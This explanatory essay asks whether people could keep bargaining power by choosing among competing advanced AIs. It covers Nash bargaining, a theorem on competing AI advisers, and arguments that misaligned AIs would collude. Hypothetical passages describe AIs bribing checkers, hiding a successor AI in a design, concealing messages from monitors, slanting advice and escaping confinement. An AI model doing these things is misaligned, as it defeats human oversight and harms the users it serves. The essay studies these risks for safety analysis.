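# Whether People Could Choose Between Competing Advanced AIs, and What Bargaining Power They Would Keep

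## What it means to choose between AIs, and where bargaining power comes from

People can already choose among AI systems built by several companies. Most AI safety research tries to make a single system do what people want. Another hope is that choice could protect people, because if many advanced AIs exist, people can deal with the ones that serve them well and avoid the rest. How much this protects them depends on whether they can tell good service from bad, and on what an AI loses when someone stops dealing with it.

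Suppose a woman wants an AI to manage her savings. She can choose from five, each of which knows far more about markets and tax than she ever will. She can compare their fees and last year's returns, but she can't follow their trades or tell whether a bad year came from bad luck, poor management, or an AI quietly steering her money to benefit someone else. Still, she can move her savings to another of the five whenever she likes, which seems to give her some bargaining power over whichever one she picks.

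### Customer, client or trading partner

A user's bargaining power depends on what she is doing when she chooses an AI. Ordinarily, she is a customer buying a product. The developer that built the AI sells its services and makes the strategic decisions, such as what fee to charge and whether the AI favours funds that pay the developer a commission. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mainly describes AI markets this way. In its model, each developer commits in advance to how its AI will converse with users, much as a company does when it releases a fixed version of an AI. In one variant, the user tests every AI and then signs up with the best. She can respond to a bad developer by taking her money elsewhere, which works to the extent that the developer needs customers.

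She might instead be appointing a representative. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting, for itself or for someone it represents. An agent with authority over her savings would negotiate fees, buy and sell, and deal with other people's agents without asking her each time. She would see few of its strategic decisions. As with a lawyer, she chose the agent because it knows more than she does, which also makes it hard for her to tell whether it is working for her. Even a loyal agent may serve her badly if the agents it negotiates with are stronger.

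Her worry about loyalty is about alignment, the degree to which an AI cares about what the people concerned care about. A misaligned AI has other goals, which may or may not come from a developer's commercial interests. Collina and colleagues point out that the strategic actors in their model could be AIs whose designers tried to align them perfectly and failed. Using words like "care" and "goal" here doesn't imply that an AI has an inner life. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) is a game-theoretic paper on whether people and AIs can go on benefiting each other. Mohseni identifies an AI's preferences from what it reliably does, which is enough for the arguments about bargaining.

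"Choosing" between AIs can also mean something much larger. If some AIs controlled resources in their own right and pursued their own goals, humanity would have to decide which of them to trade with, supply with electricity or shut out. Nobody would have appointed these AIs, and nobody could dismiss them. They would be strategic parties, and humanity would be another if it could act as one. That is a lot to assume, since a boycott does little if half the world ignores it.

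A company loses revenue when a subscriber leaves, but an AI with its own power stations might lose nothing if people stopped dealing with it. People arguing about competition can easily make the mistake of generalizing from the first case to the second.

### Several AIs, or one in control

Every kind of choice needs an alternative that the rejected party does not control. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. That agency could be a superintelligent machine, meaning one far beyond human ability, or a world government, elected or not. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several AIs or groups of AIs hold power, and none can dictate to the rest.

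Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents, each with its own goals, and that a machine at the top might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. People therefore could not tell which of these worlds they live in by counting AIs. Under such a singleton, the woman could still have her five managers, all competing hard, and her choice would affect her returns. It would not protect her from anything the ruling AI wanted to do, since all five would operate on that AI's terms. So the question of whether choice protects people arises only in a multipolar world. Bargaining requires only two parties, so people could bargain even with a single ruling AI if they had something it wanted.

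A multipolar outcome, in which several powerful AIs coexist, is not guaranteed. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the outcome as a race. The first powerful AI has a motive to disable potential rivals, and it ends up alone if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second AI's lag behind it plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. In one of their examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, the attack takes 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner drops to about 0.3 per cent. Their provisional estimates favour the attacker, and Bostrom also thought a singleton more likely than not.

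Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nonetheless hope for several AIs. They reason that if one AI in ten were aligned, a single ruling AI would have a one-in-ten chance of being friendly, while a large population would include many aligned AIs that could side with people. They tentatively judge a large population safer, but people could become casualties if the AIs fought long wars with each other.

### Dividing 100

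Game theory's standard account of what two parties will agree on starts with what each would end up with if bargaining failed, which later writers call the disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took this outcome as his zero point and listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides, ruling out deals the parties would not have picked anyway should change nothing, and parties in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Given his way of measuring what each side wants, the only rule that meets these conditions is to pick the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. When both sides can count their gains in money, this means splitting whatever agreement adds equally.

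Suppose that people and an AI have 100 to divide. If talks fail, people will have 10 and the AI will have 60. Failure yields 70 in all and agreement yields 100, so the surplus is 30, and each side takes half of it on top of its disagreement point:

- people get 10 + 15 = 25;
- the AI gets 60 + 15 = 75.

The product of the gains is 15 × 15 = 225, and every other division gives a smaller product. For instance, if people get 20 and the AI gets 80, the product is 10 × 20 = 200.

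If people had 30 before AI, the agreement leaves them 5 worse off than they used to be. Yet it is peaceful, it wastes nothing, and both sides accept it because both do better than they would without it. The terms depend on what people would get by refusing today, not on their pre-AI baseline, which is how well off they were before AI. This gap is central to Mohseni's argument that AI can leave people worse off without any breach of the peace.

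Refusing would leave people with 10, even if they once had 30, because the AI can make them worse off without their consent. Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither side can do this to the other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role, where a party's disagreement point reflects what the other side can do to it. The AI would not need to use violence to lower people's disagreement point. Mohseni observes that an AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials already reduces what they would keep if cooperation ended. If the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything people have, their disagreement point would stay at 30, the surplus would be only 10, and people would end up with 35.

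The baseline is a test of whether people gain from AI. Mohseni does not offer it as a standard of fairness, and someone who thinks people deserve half of the 100 will also find 35 a poor result.

Mohseni argues that bargaining theory can describe how two populations live together even if they never negotiate. The theory requires only that the parties can want different things, that each can affect how the other fares, and that what each gets depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. An AI that pays for human labour only because its data centres would otherwise fail is bargaining in this sense.

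### Leverage, independence and bargaining weight

People do better in the example if they can make failure worse for the AI. Leverage is the ability to withhold what the other side needs or to impose costs on it. Withholding works only while the AI depends on people, and the measure of that is its independence: the fraction of its output, written θ (theta), that it could still produce without human cooperation. The AI in the example produces 100 with people's help and 60 without it, so θ is 0.6. It would never leave people more than 40, because beyond that point it does better alone. Should θ reach 0.7, the most it would leave them falls to 30, and no deal it would accept makes people better off than they were before AI. (All this supposes an AI that does not care about people and that people cannot hurt. An aligned AI might give them more than it had to.)

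The other kind of leverage, the ability to destroy some of what the AI would have after a breakdown, works even if the AI needs nothing. If people could destroy 20, the AI's disagreement point would fall from 60 to 40, the surplus would grow to 50, and people would get 35. The table compares these variations, with the surplus split equally in each.

| Situation | People's disagreement point | AI's disagreement point | Surplus | People get | AI gets |
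|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| AI cannot reduce what people have | 30 | 60 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| People can impose a cost of 20 on the AI | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| AI's independence rises to 0.8 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |

An equal split depends on Nash's explicit assumption that the two sides have equal bargaining skill. Few people would assume this of the woman and an AI that manages money. Later versions of the theory therefore add a bargaining weight, p, for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. In the money example, the AI gets a fraction p of the surplus, so p = 0.5 is an even split. At p = 0.8, people get 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16, and as p approaches 1, their total falls toward the 10 they would have had with no deal.

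Bargaining power depends partly on patience. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers while the prize shrinks, and the side that minds waiting less can hold out for more. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, derives an even split from a different model, in which each player chooses how tough to be and being tougher raises the risk of a breakdown. In that model, the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. This matters for people's position, because a party that would drop to 10 if talks failed has good reason to be cautious.

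Bargaining power in the everyday sense includes a party's disagreement point, leverage and bargaining weight. Mohseni uses the phrase more narrowly, for p alone. Bargaining weight matters only while there is a surplus to divide. If people's cooperation adds nothing to what the AI can do alone, and they cannot hurt it, skilful negotiation will not help them.

The freedom to switch managers improves the woman's disagreement point with the first AI, because if they fail to agree she can take a rival AI's offer instead of investing the money herself. But the first AI also has to lose something if she leaves. Biologists have studied the same problem in partnerships between species, where an organism can guard against exploitation by choosing among partners or by punishing bad ones. Mohseni reports from that literature that both methods require the ability to withhold something the partner needs.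 Withholding her fees would hurt a developer that depends on fees, but not an AI that has its own income and no use for customers.

### Four views

How much of this hold would survive in a world of very capable AIs is in dispute, and the dispute has four main positions.

1. Competition makes AIs serve the people who choose between them, and Collina and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it can do so even when no single AI is well aligned. This view depends on whether people have real alternatives and can judge between them.
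2. Advanced AIs will side with one another and leave people out, so that plans to play them off against each other fail, as the Alignment Forum post *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues. Here the question is whether rival AIs have different faults and remain rivals.
3. Choice loses its value once AIs no longer need people, because an AI that neither needs, fears nor cares about them has, on Mohseni's account, no reason to leave them anything it could use. The answer turns on how far AIs and institutions still depend on people, and on which people.
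4. Trade, property and law can protect even people whom AIs do not need; the economist Robin Hanson, for one, holds that they could live on income from what they own, under a law that all parties accept. For that, people would have to secure lasting terms while they still have leverage, and it is an open question whether they can.

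## The view that competition makes AIs serve the people who choose

The first of the four views is that people could manage advanced AIs by using one to check another, as they often do with human experts they can't judge themselves. A defendant who knows no law hires a lawyer to find the flaws in the prosecution's case, and a patient who doubts a diagnosis asks another doctor. Some people who hold this view argue from history, while Collina and colleagues argue from a theorem about competing advisers.

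### AIs that hold one another to account

The science-fiction writer David Brin has made the historical argument for years. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) writes that rivalry among lawyers, businesses or scientists is the only method that ever tamed human predators, and he thinks it could work on AIs too. He calls it reciprocal accountability. A person need not understand what a powerful AI is doing if a second AI does and would gain by exposing it. Brin counts markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as such systems because rivals in each compete under rules and catch one another's errors. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* traces the idea to a book of the same name by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which predates Brin's writing on it.

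An AI can be held to account only if it is a distinct individual. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, complains that almost everyone in the field pictures AIs as corporate slaves, a blob that spreads without limit, or one monolithic ruler. He would rather they were individuals. Techstrong TV's interview *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) presents his proposals to give every agent a unique digital licence and to use "white hat" AIs to fight harmful ones on people's behalf. A licence would presumably let other AIs trace a fraud to the agent that committed it, so that agent would have a reputation to lose.

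Brin has little faith in the alternatives to competition. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, Brin argues that programmed ethics will never work, but that ethics might emerge among AIs that stay sceptical of each other. Brin (2026), in *AIlien Minds*, also argues against confining AIs to isolated servers, because some will eventually escape and all later AIs will descend from those.

Brin is less sure that AIs would stay apart. He notes that an AI can split itself into independent units whenever it likes, but may struggle to keep them separate enough to compete sincerely. He also accepts that competition decays unless somebody writes and enforces the rules, and he imagines a light-handed "overmind" that might do so. But an overmind strong enough to discipline every other AI would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, however gently it ruled, and people would again depend on the goals of a single AI.

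The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, uses the US Constitution as its model for AIs. The institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technologies, argues that James Madison already faced an alignment problem, because large institutions are more powerful than any citizen and nobody knows how to give them the right goals. The framers mainly wanted to prevent tyranny, not to create a perfect government. They therefore gave each official as little power as the job required and set the institutions against one another, accepting that this would cause delays. The institute recommends the same approach for AIs. If each AI is a small player among many with different goals, it benefits from a framework of voluntary exchange in which it can get others to work for it, so it has a reason to uphold that framework.

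The chapter also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects many AIs to stop the occasional bad one, much as the good majority of people contain the rest. His argument assumes that most AIs are good, while Madison's is supposed to work even if none are, because it relies on their ambitions conflicting.

Such checks would supplement what the person giving an AI a task can do herself. She can select the AI, inspect its workings, limit what it may do, explain her request, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Foresight Institute authors recommend combining these methods, since each has gaps that another can cover. For instance, computer security can stop an AI from taking forbidden actions, but an AI that profits from misusing the permitted ones will still do harm, so its rewards matter as well.

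It is unclear how far the constitutional precedent applies to AIs. Madison's institutions consisted of people, who feel shame and are fairly bad at faking their motives. The institute concedes that AIs may have neither weakness, and it describes an experiment in which one AI hid insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather and a second AI decoded it. The precedent also shows that a balance among powerful institutions can last a long time without helping people who have no standing in it, since the Constitution's checks and balances coexisted with slavery for more than seventy years.

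### The chance that at least one AI is aligned

A simpler argument for having many AIs uses only probability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. If there are ten AIs and their chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one is aligned. With twenty-two AIs, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

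This argument depends mostly on the AIs succeeding or failing independently. If all ten developers use similar data and methods, a flaw in one AI may well appear in all of them. In the extreme case, where they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 10 per cent, the same as for a single AI.

Even a favorable result from this calculation shows only that an aligned AI exists. The user still has to find it among nine others that may all claim to be aligned, and it may be too weak to protect her from the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their hopes on a critical mass of aligned AIs. They add that people might keep some influence even if most AIs are misaligned, by joining coalitions as small states do in international politics.

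### Competing to advise the user

Collina and colleagues don't assume that any of the AIs is aligned. They describe a doctor who consults several AIs about treatments. Each AI aims to help patients get better, but also to get her to prescribe the drug made by the company that paid for it. What one company gains from a biased prescription, another loses, and they find that this is enough to protect the doctor if she can choose between the AIs.

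The version of their model closest to ordinary practice has three stages:

1. Each developer fixes how its AI will converse.
2. The user learns how all the AIs behave and picks the one that promises her the best results on average.
3. She talks to that AI and then decides what to do.

In the model, every AI's payoff depends on what she does, even if she turned that AI down. The AIs compete to influence her decision. Unlike sellers in an ordinary market, they don't want her fees, and they gain nothing merely from being chosen.

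Suppose a user has one of two equally likely illnesses, and drug A works better for one and drug B for the other. The right drug is worth 0.6 to her and the wrong one 0.4. Two AIs can tell which illness she has. Each values her health exactly as she does, but adds 0.3 if she takes its sponsor's drug and subtracts 0.3 if she takes the other.

| What the user takes | User | A's AI | B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
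| Drug A, and it is right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Drug A, and it is wrong | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Drug B, and it is right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Drug B, and it is wrong | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Suppose she has picked A's AI and it always recommends drug A. She learns nothing about her illness from this advice, so she can do no better than follow it. She gets the right drug half the time and averages 0.5. A's AI averages 0.8 and B's AI averages 0.2.

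B's AI can improve on this by offering to tell her the truth about her illness. She would switch to it, because she gets 0.6 if she takes the right drug every time. B's AI would also get 0.6, rather than 0.2, because she would take its sponsor's drug half the time and always benefit from what she took.

A milder bias wouldn't stop B's AI from winning her over. Suppose A's AI tells the truth whenever she needs drug A, but also recommends A half the time when she needs B. She now averages 0.55, A's AI 0.7 and B's AI 0.4, so B's AI still gains by offering fully truthful advice. It could do even better for a while by slanting its advice towards B slightly less than A's AI slants towards A. A's AI would then have the same reason to offer her less slanted advice, and the slant would shrink with each round.

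Once both AIs offer full disclosure, all three parties average 0.6. Neither AI can do better by returning to its earlier strategy, because the user would choose the other AI. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own strategy alone, and it holds even though both AIs would still prefer to promote their sponsors' drugs.

### The general result

The example works because the two AIs' biases cancel. Averaging their payoffs in any row of the table gives exactly the user's payoff. Collina and colleagues call the general condition market alignment: a weighted mix of the rival AIs' goals comes close to the user's goals, even if no single AI's goals do. Write *u(a, y)* for what the user gets from action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and *Uᵢ(a, y)* for what the *i*-th AI gets, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The AIs have market alignment with error ε if there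 are weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

|*w₁U₁(a, y)* + … + *wₖUₖ(a, y)* + *c* − *u(a, y)*| ≤ ε.

The user doesn't need to know the weights, as long as they exist. In the drug example, each weight is one half, and *c* and ε are both 0.

The theorem is that in every Nash equilibrium of the choosing game, the user on average gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε. The reasoning starts from a hypothetical equilibrium in which she gets less.

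1. Any one of the AIs could start conversing exactly as a perfectly aligned AI would. She would then pick it, because it would offer her more than she has now. The results would be the same whichever AI made the switch.
2. In a Nash equilibrium no AI gains by switching. Each AI must therefore do at least as well now as it would if she had perfectly aligned advice.
3. If that is true of each AI, it is true of any weighted mix of their payoffs, including the mix that resembles the user's goals.
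4. That mix can misstate the user's own payoff, apart from the constant, by at most ε in the present situation and by at most ε under aligned advice. Since the mix is no lower now than it would be under aligned advice, her own payoff can be lower by 2ε at most. This contradicts the assumption that she was getting less.

The number of AIs does not appear in the bound, and adding a second AI with the same goals as the first does not help the user. If the maker of drug A sponsored both AIs in the example, each would average 0.8 as long as the user always took drug A, and neither would gain by telling her the truth. She could choose freely between them and still get only 0.5. By the definition above, ε would be 0.3, so the theorem would guarantee her only 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which is worse than guessing.

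Differing biases don't help either if the AIs ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1, and the two lawyers' payoffs add up to hers. If each lawyer acts as though the judge would hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no further information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just accurate enough for the judge to acquit. Even with both accounts, she averages only 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. She benefits when each lawyer responds to what the other offers.

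The theorem also has two variants in which the user talks to all the AIs before deciding. In one, she reasons perfectly, and the same 2ε bound holds if an aligned AI could have led her to the best action. In the other, she can make mistakes. She honestly reports her current estimates in each round and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but does not always choose the best. She still ends up near the best possible result if her information and the AIs' overlap in a certain way and the conversation goes on long enough. With two possible actions and a 5 per cent chance that the conversation fails to settle, the formula in the proof gives a worst case of over a hundred trillion rounds to get the error in her estimates down to 0.1. Real conversations may settle far sooner, but the proof does not show that they do.

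Economists studied competing persuaders before anyone applied the idea to AI. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed that full disclosure can be an equilibrium, because if two persuaders both reveal everything, neither can keep the listener uninformed by going silent. Their result allows for other equilibria in which she learns less. Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues considered a listener who picks just one persuader, as in the drug example, and found that competition can force the persuaders to tell her everything. They assumed that the persuaders are unsure of one another's goals and that each has some chance of being perfectly aligned with the listener. Collina and colleagues' bound requires neither assumption and holds in every equilibrium.

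### Do the faults of different AIs cancel?

The biases in a market could cancel in two ways. Sponsors may have opposed interests, as the drug companies do. Or developers may all aim at the user's goals but miss in different directions, so that their mistakes average out.

Collina and colleagues calculate how many AIs the second route would need. They assume that each AI's goals differ from the user's only by independent random errors that average zero. Even for the small drug example, with two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 AIs to be 95 per cent sure of an error no greater than 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula allows for errors of any size within the 0-to-1 scale. Still, the paper lists only six companies as examples of today's providers.

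Their experiments test whether a mix of AIs comes closer to a person's judgments than any single AI does. For the first, they took 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, was instructed to judge like an ordinary person with common sense and scored each scenario from 0 to 100. These scores stood in for the person's values. A larger model then rephrased the instructions in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each version, which gave 100 slightly different "AIs". They fitted the weights of the mix on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

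With all 100 in the pool, the best weighted mix had a mean squared error about 52 per cent below that of the best single AI. They repeated the exercise with film ratings from MovieLens, using real viewers' average ratings as the user's values. The error fell by 71 per cent when the weights had to add up to 1, and by 75 per cent without that limit. Squaring exaggerates these gains, and the typical size of an error fell by about 31 per cent for ETHICS and between 46 and 50 per cent for MovieLens. Results were similar when the AIs had more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

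The weights mattered a great deal. A plain average of the 100 AIs did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single AI. This counts against the idea that developers' mistakes simply average out, since a plain average should then do well. Rephrasing the prompts evidently left the AIs with some errors in common, which is unsurprising because they all use the same model. The success of the weighted mixes fits the theorem better, since the theorem requires only that some suitable set of weights exists.

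The polling data are closer to a real market. The researchers compared answers from nine language models with each person's answers to Pew Research surveys on subjects such as race, gender and climate. They used 50 randomly chosen respondents from each of four surveys. A weighted mix of models consistently matched people's answers better than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved as the pool of models grew.

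These experiments don't measure ε directly, because they report average errors, while the definition of market alignment limits the largest error. A mix of AIs could match a person's views on nearly every question and still be badly wrong about one that matters to her. The proof requires slightly less than the definition, since the mix must be accurate only for outcomes that can arise in equilibrium or under aligned advice. But those outcomes may include the decisions on which the AIs have the strongest incentive to mislead her.

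The last set of experiments simulated the competition itself, using tables of payoffs for a user and up to six AIs instead of language models. Each AI began by offering the advice that suited it best, and the user chose the offer that was least bad for her. The AIs she had rejected then took turns making her better offers whenever they would gain by doing so, until none could. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

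In the simulations, the user never did worse than the theorem's bound. Her payoff in the worst equilibrium equalled the bound in some cases, but in most it was higher, so the bound is often pessimistic. In most cases, much of the benefit came from adding a second AI, which left the user far better off than she was with one. This is encouraging if only a few advanced AIs end up competing.

### What the theorem assumes

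The user in the model knows how every AI will behave before she picks one. She doesn't need to see inside them, and Collina and colleagues suggest that she could learn this from how each has answered her and others in the past. But she must work out which AI will serve her best on average, and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her. In the drug example, B's AI has a reason to offer full disclosure only because she can tell it from a convincing imitation. The woman choosing a manager for her savings has roughly the same problem, since she can't tell whether a poor result was due to bad luck or to a manager acting in bad faith.

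The AIs she chooses between also have to know the same things. In the model, they all observe the same facts about the world, so any of them could give her the advice that a perfectly aligned AI would give. If only A's AI could diagnose her illness, B's AI would have nothing to offer her, however strong its incentive to win her over. An AI far ahead of its rivals could likewise slant its advice with little risk of losing her, as long as she remained better off with it than with any other.

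AIs must also stick to the behaviour the user chose them for. This assumption suits a model that a developer trains at great expense and then releases in fixed form. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that it may suit later AIs less well, as they come to remember past dealings and adapt. Competition would not constrain an AI that could behave well while the user compared the candidates and differently once she had chosen it. Collina and colleagues also assume a single user, or many users who all want the same thing, and AIs that find an equilibrium, which is computationally hard even in simpler games.

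Most importantly, she keeps the final decision. The AIs affect the outcome only through what they tell her, and she then takes whichever drug she thinks best. By contrast, an agent that manages her savings can buy and sell without asking, so a rival's honest advice may reach her after the money is gone. Her decision also gives her leverage in the model. An AI that does not need customers will still compete to advise her if her decisions affect whether it achieves its goals. If they do not, it has no reason to compete, and if this is true of all the AIs, no mix of their goals can resemble hers.

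Finally, the AIs must not collude against the people choosing between them. Collina and colleagues assume this by using Nash equilibrium, which considers only what each AI could gain by acting alone. In the drug example, the two AIs get a total of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 when the user always takes drug A and 1.2 under full disclosure, so they could not both gain by colluding to mislead her, however they split the total.

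This depends on the AIs having equally strong biases. Suppose that A's AI adds or subtracts 0.4 for its sponsor, and B's AI only 0.1. The biases still cancel exactly if the mix gives A's AI a weight of one fifth and B's AI four fifths, so ε is still 0 and the theorem still guarantees the user 0.6. But if she always takes drug A, A's AI now gets 0.9 and B's AI 0.4, or 1.3 in all. If A's AI could transfer 0.25 to B's AI in return for its silence, each would end up with 0.65, more than the 0.6 they would get from honest competition. The user would get 0.5 again, whichever of the two AIs she chose.

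## The view that advanced AIs will cooperate with one another and leave people out

The bribe in the drug example would work only if B's AI could trust A's AI to pay, since no court would enforce a contract to mislead a patient. Many human conspiracies fail because the conspirators can't trust each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects superintelligent AIs to avoid this problem because they could check each other's intentions directly.

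Yudkowsky argues this in points 34 and 35 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he first published in 2022. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks the natural outcome is that the twenty cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He argues that people can't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell which promises it will keep. In point 35, he argues that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code, or even about what that code probably is, because they can then behave like a single agent.

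In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one AI to design molecular machines and another to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to whatever agent checks its designs, if they pass. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve them. Yudkowsky also gives a version without promises, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. The checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the two of them, so it passes the design, and the people in charge see only that it passed.

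### What misaligned AIs could gain from each other

An AI that wants staples and an AI that wants paperclips have different goals but not opposite ones, so both can gain from a deal. Suppose each values control of the whole universe at 1 and expects people to switch it off, which is worth 0, unless the two join forces. If they join forces and then toss a coin for the universe, the deal has an expected value of 0.5 for each. They would have nothing to gain only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it wanted its own. The coin toss would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to each, the same as being switched off.

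Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubts that anyone could build such a pair with current training methods. Roughly opposed goals might still help. In *On heterogeneous objectives*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) suggests having two AIs play a game in which one's gain is nearly the other's loss, so that few deals would benefit both.

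People can also make their own offers. If the conspiracy had only a one-in-ten chance of success, it would be worth a twentieth of the universe to each AI, and people could outbid it by promising more than that to an AI that exposed the other. If success were certain, they would have to offer more than half. An AI that could get most of what it wanted from a small share might accept less, but people have a much better chance of breaking up an alliance while its success is in doubt.

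An AI might also expect an AI partner to turn on it once people had lost power. People may seem like safer allies, since they would be less able to overpower it later. But AIs may find each other easier to trust.

### How AIs could come to trust each other

Christiano shows how hard it can be to rule out collusion. In one example, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1, but if the other agent steps in, that agent earns 1 and the thief loses 2. Since an agent always gains by stepping in, it seems that neither would steal. But if each can commit to interfering only if the other does, both steal every day and neither interferes. Christiano then removes one means of collusion after another, and each time finds a way for the agents to collude anyway.

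| What the designers rule out | How the agents might still collude |
|---|---|
| Binding commitments | They meet every day, and each lets the other steal as long as it gets the same treatment |
| Repeated meetings | They observe each other's reasoning or talk, and alter their own beliefs or plans in a way that works as a promise |
| Communication and any view of each other's reasoning | Each knows how the other thinks and works out what it will do |
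| Ways of making decisions that exploit this knowledge | One of them runs a simulation of the other |

He doesn't know whether the list is complete. He argues that designers who rely on barriers must block every route, because the agents need only one.

Some of these routes are harder than they look. Today's AIs consist largely of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can simply read an AI's goals from those numbers. Peter McCluskey, a blogger who has compared Yudkowsky's position with the Foresight Institute's, points out that an AI's goals may not fit any explicit formula, and that it might deceive others about what code it is running. Even someone who could read one copy perfectly would learn little about copies elsewhere.

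The Alignment Forum post *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* addresses the same question and is more optimistic that AIs could cooperate. It argues that if people could solve alignment in principle, superintelligences should be able to solve it for themselves. They could then build a common successor whose goals are a weighted mix of their own, and hand over their resources to it. People who hadn't solved alignment couldn't safely join, because they couldn't check whether the successor included their values.

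If the AIs disagreed about the facts, their best deal would adjust each one's priority over time instead of using a fixed mix. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. To reach a deal where neither party could do better without the other doing worse, the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and over time give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Two AIs would both welcome these terms if each was confident of being right. People would have less reason to, because an AI that forecast better than they did would gain priority at their expense.

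The post also describes a form of trust that requires no communication. Good reasoners should come to think alike because there is only one set of facts to be right about, so each superintelligence could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If it decided to conspire and share the proceeds honestly, it could infer that the others would too. The post compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without planning it. A third suspect, whom neither knows well, gives a different story and appears to be lying.

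But good predictions don't by themselves produce cooperation. Two chess players can anticipate each other well and still play to win. If B's AI were sure that A's AI would pay whatever happened, it could take the money and tell the user the truth anyway. The argument works only for an AI that treats its own decision as determining what similar AIs will decide, and Christiano notes that developers have a good deal of influence over how an AI makes decisions. Even AIs that think alike may not agree on how to divide the gains, since many divisions would leave both better off.

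### Why people might have no say in the deal

The post's main argument doesn't depend on any of this. Powerful groups that hate each other, such as rival colonisers, have often cooperated to exploit weaker ones. According to the post, this happens because powerful groups can talk to each other more often and more easily than weaker groups can talk to them.

It imagines a pre-industrial tribe in territory that two hostile industrial nations want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and he asks for little. But the two nations meet with each other far more often than with him. In one of these meetings, the nation he approached hints at his offer to gain an advantage in another dispute. Its rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable. Eventually the rival makes a counter-offer when he isn't there to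 improve his, and the nations settle the matter between themselves.

This is plausible, but the opposite has also happened. Siam stayed independent in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, although it lost a lot of territory. Rival AIs might likewise prefer to leave something in human hands rather than let the other take it. Part of the tribe's problem is also that it is too slow, and people could reduce that problem by having AIs negotiate for them. They would then need at least one loyal AI that could keep up with the rest.

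Yudkowsky has a similar objection to elaborate schemes with many AIs. Anyone who understood these AIs well enough to join their deals, he argues, could simply bargain with one of them. But people may not need that much understanding, because an AI could act first by handing over evidence of a plot. People could check the evidence and then reward the AI, without ever reading its code. The AI would have to trust people to reward it, but it could at least study their laws and their record of keeping promises. If exposure meant a shutdown for every conspirator except the informer, each would also have to consider that another might inform on the others first.

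People would have to be able to check the evidence, though, since an AI could also falsely accuse an honest rival of plotting in order to get rid of it. They would also have to notice messages between the AIs, which the post warns superintelligences could hide in slightly odd phrasing or programming habits that only another superintelligence would recognise. An AI assigned to report such messages might be persuaded by the first one it read to side with the sender.

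### Tipping the balance between two AIs

According to a comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, people could decide the winner of a conflict between two closely matched superintelligences, even if people could not control or defeat either one.

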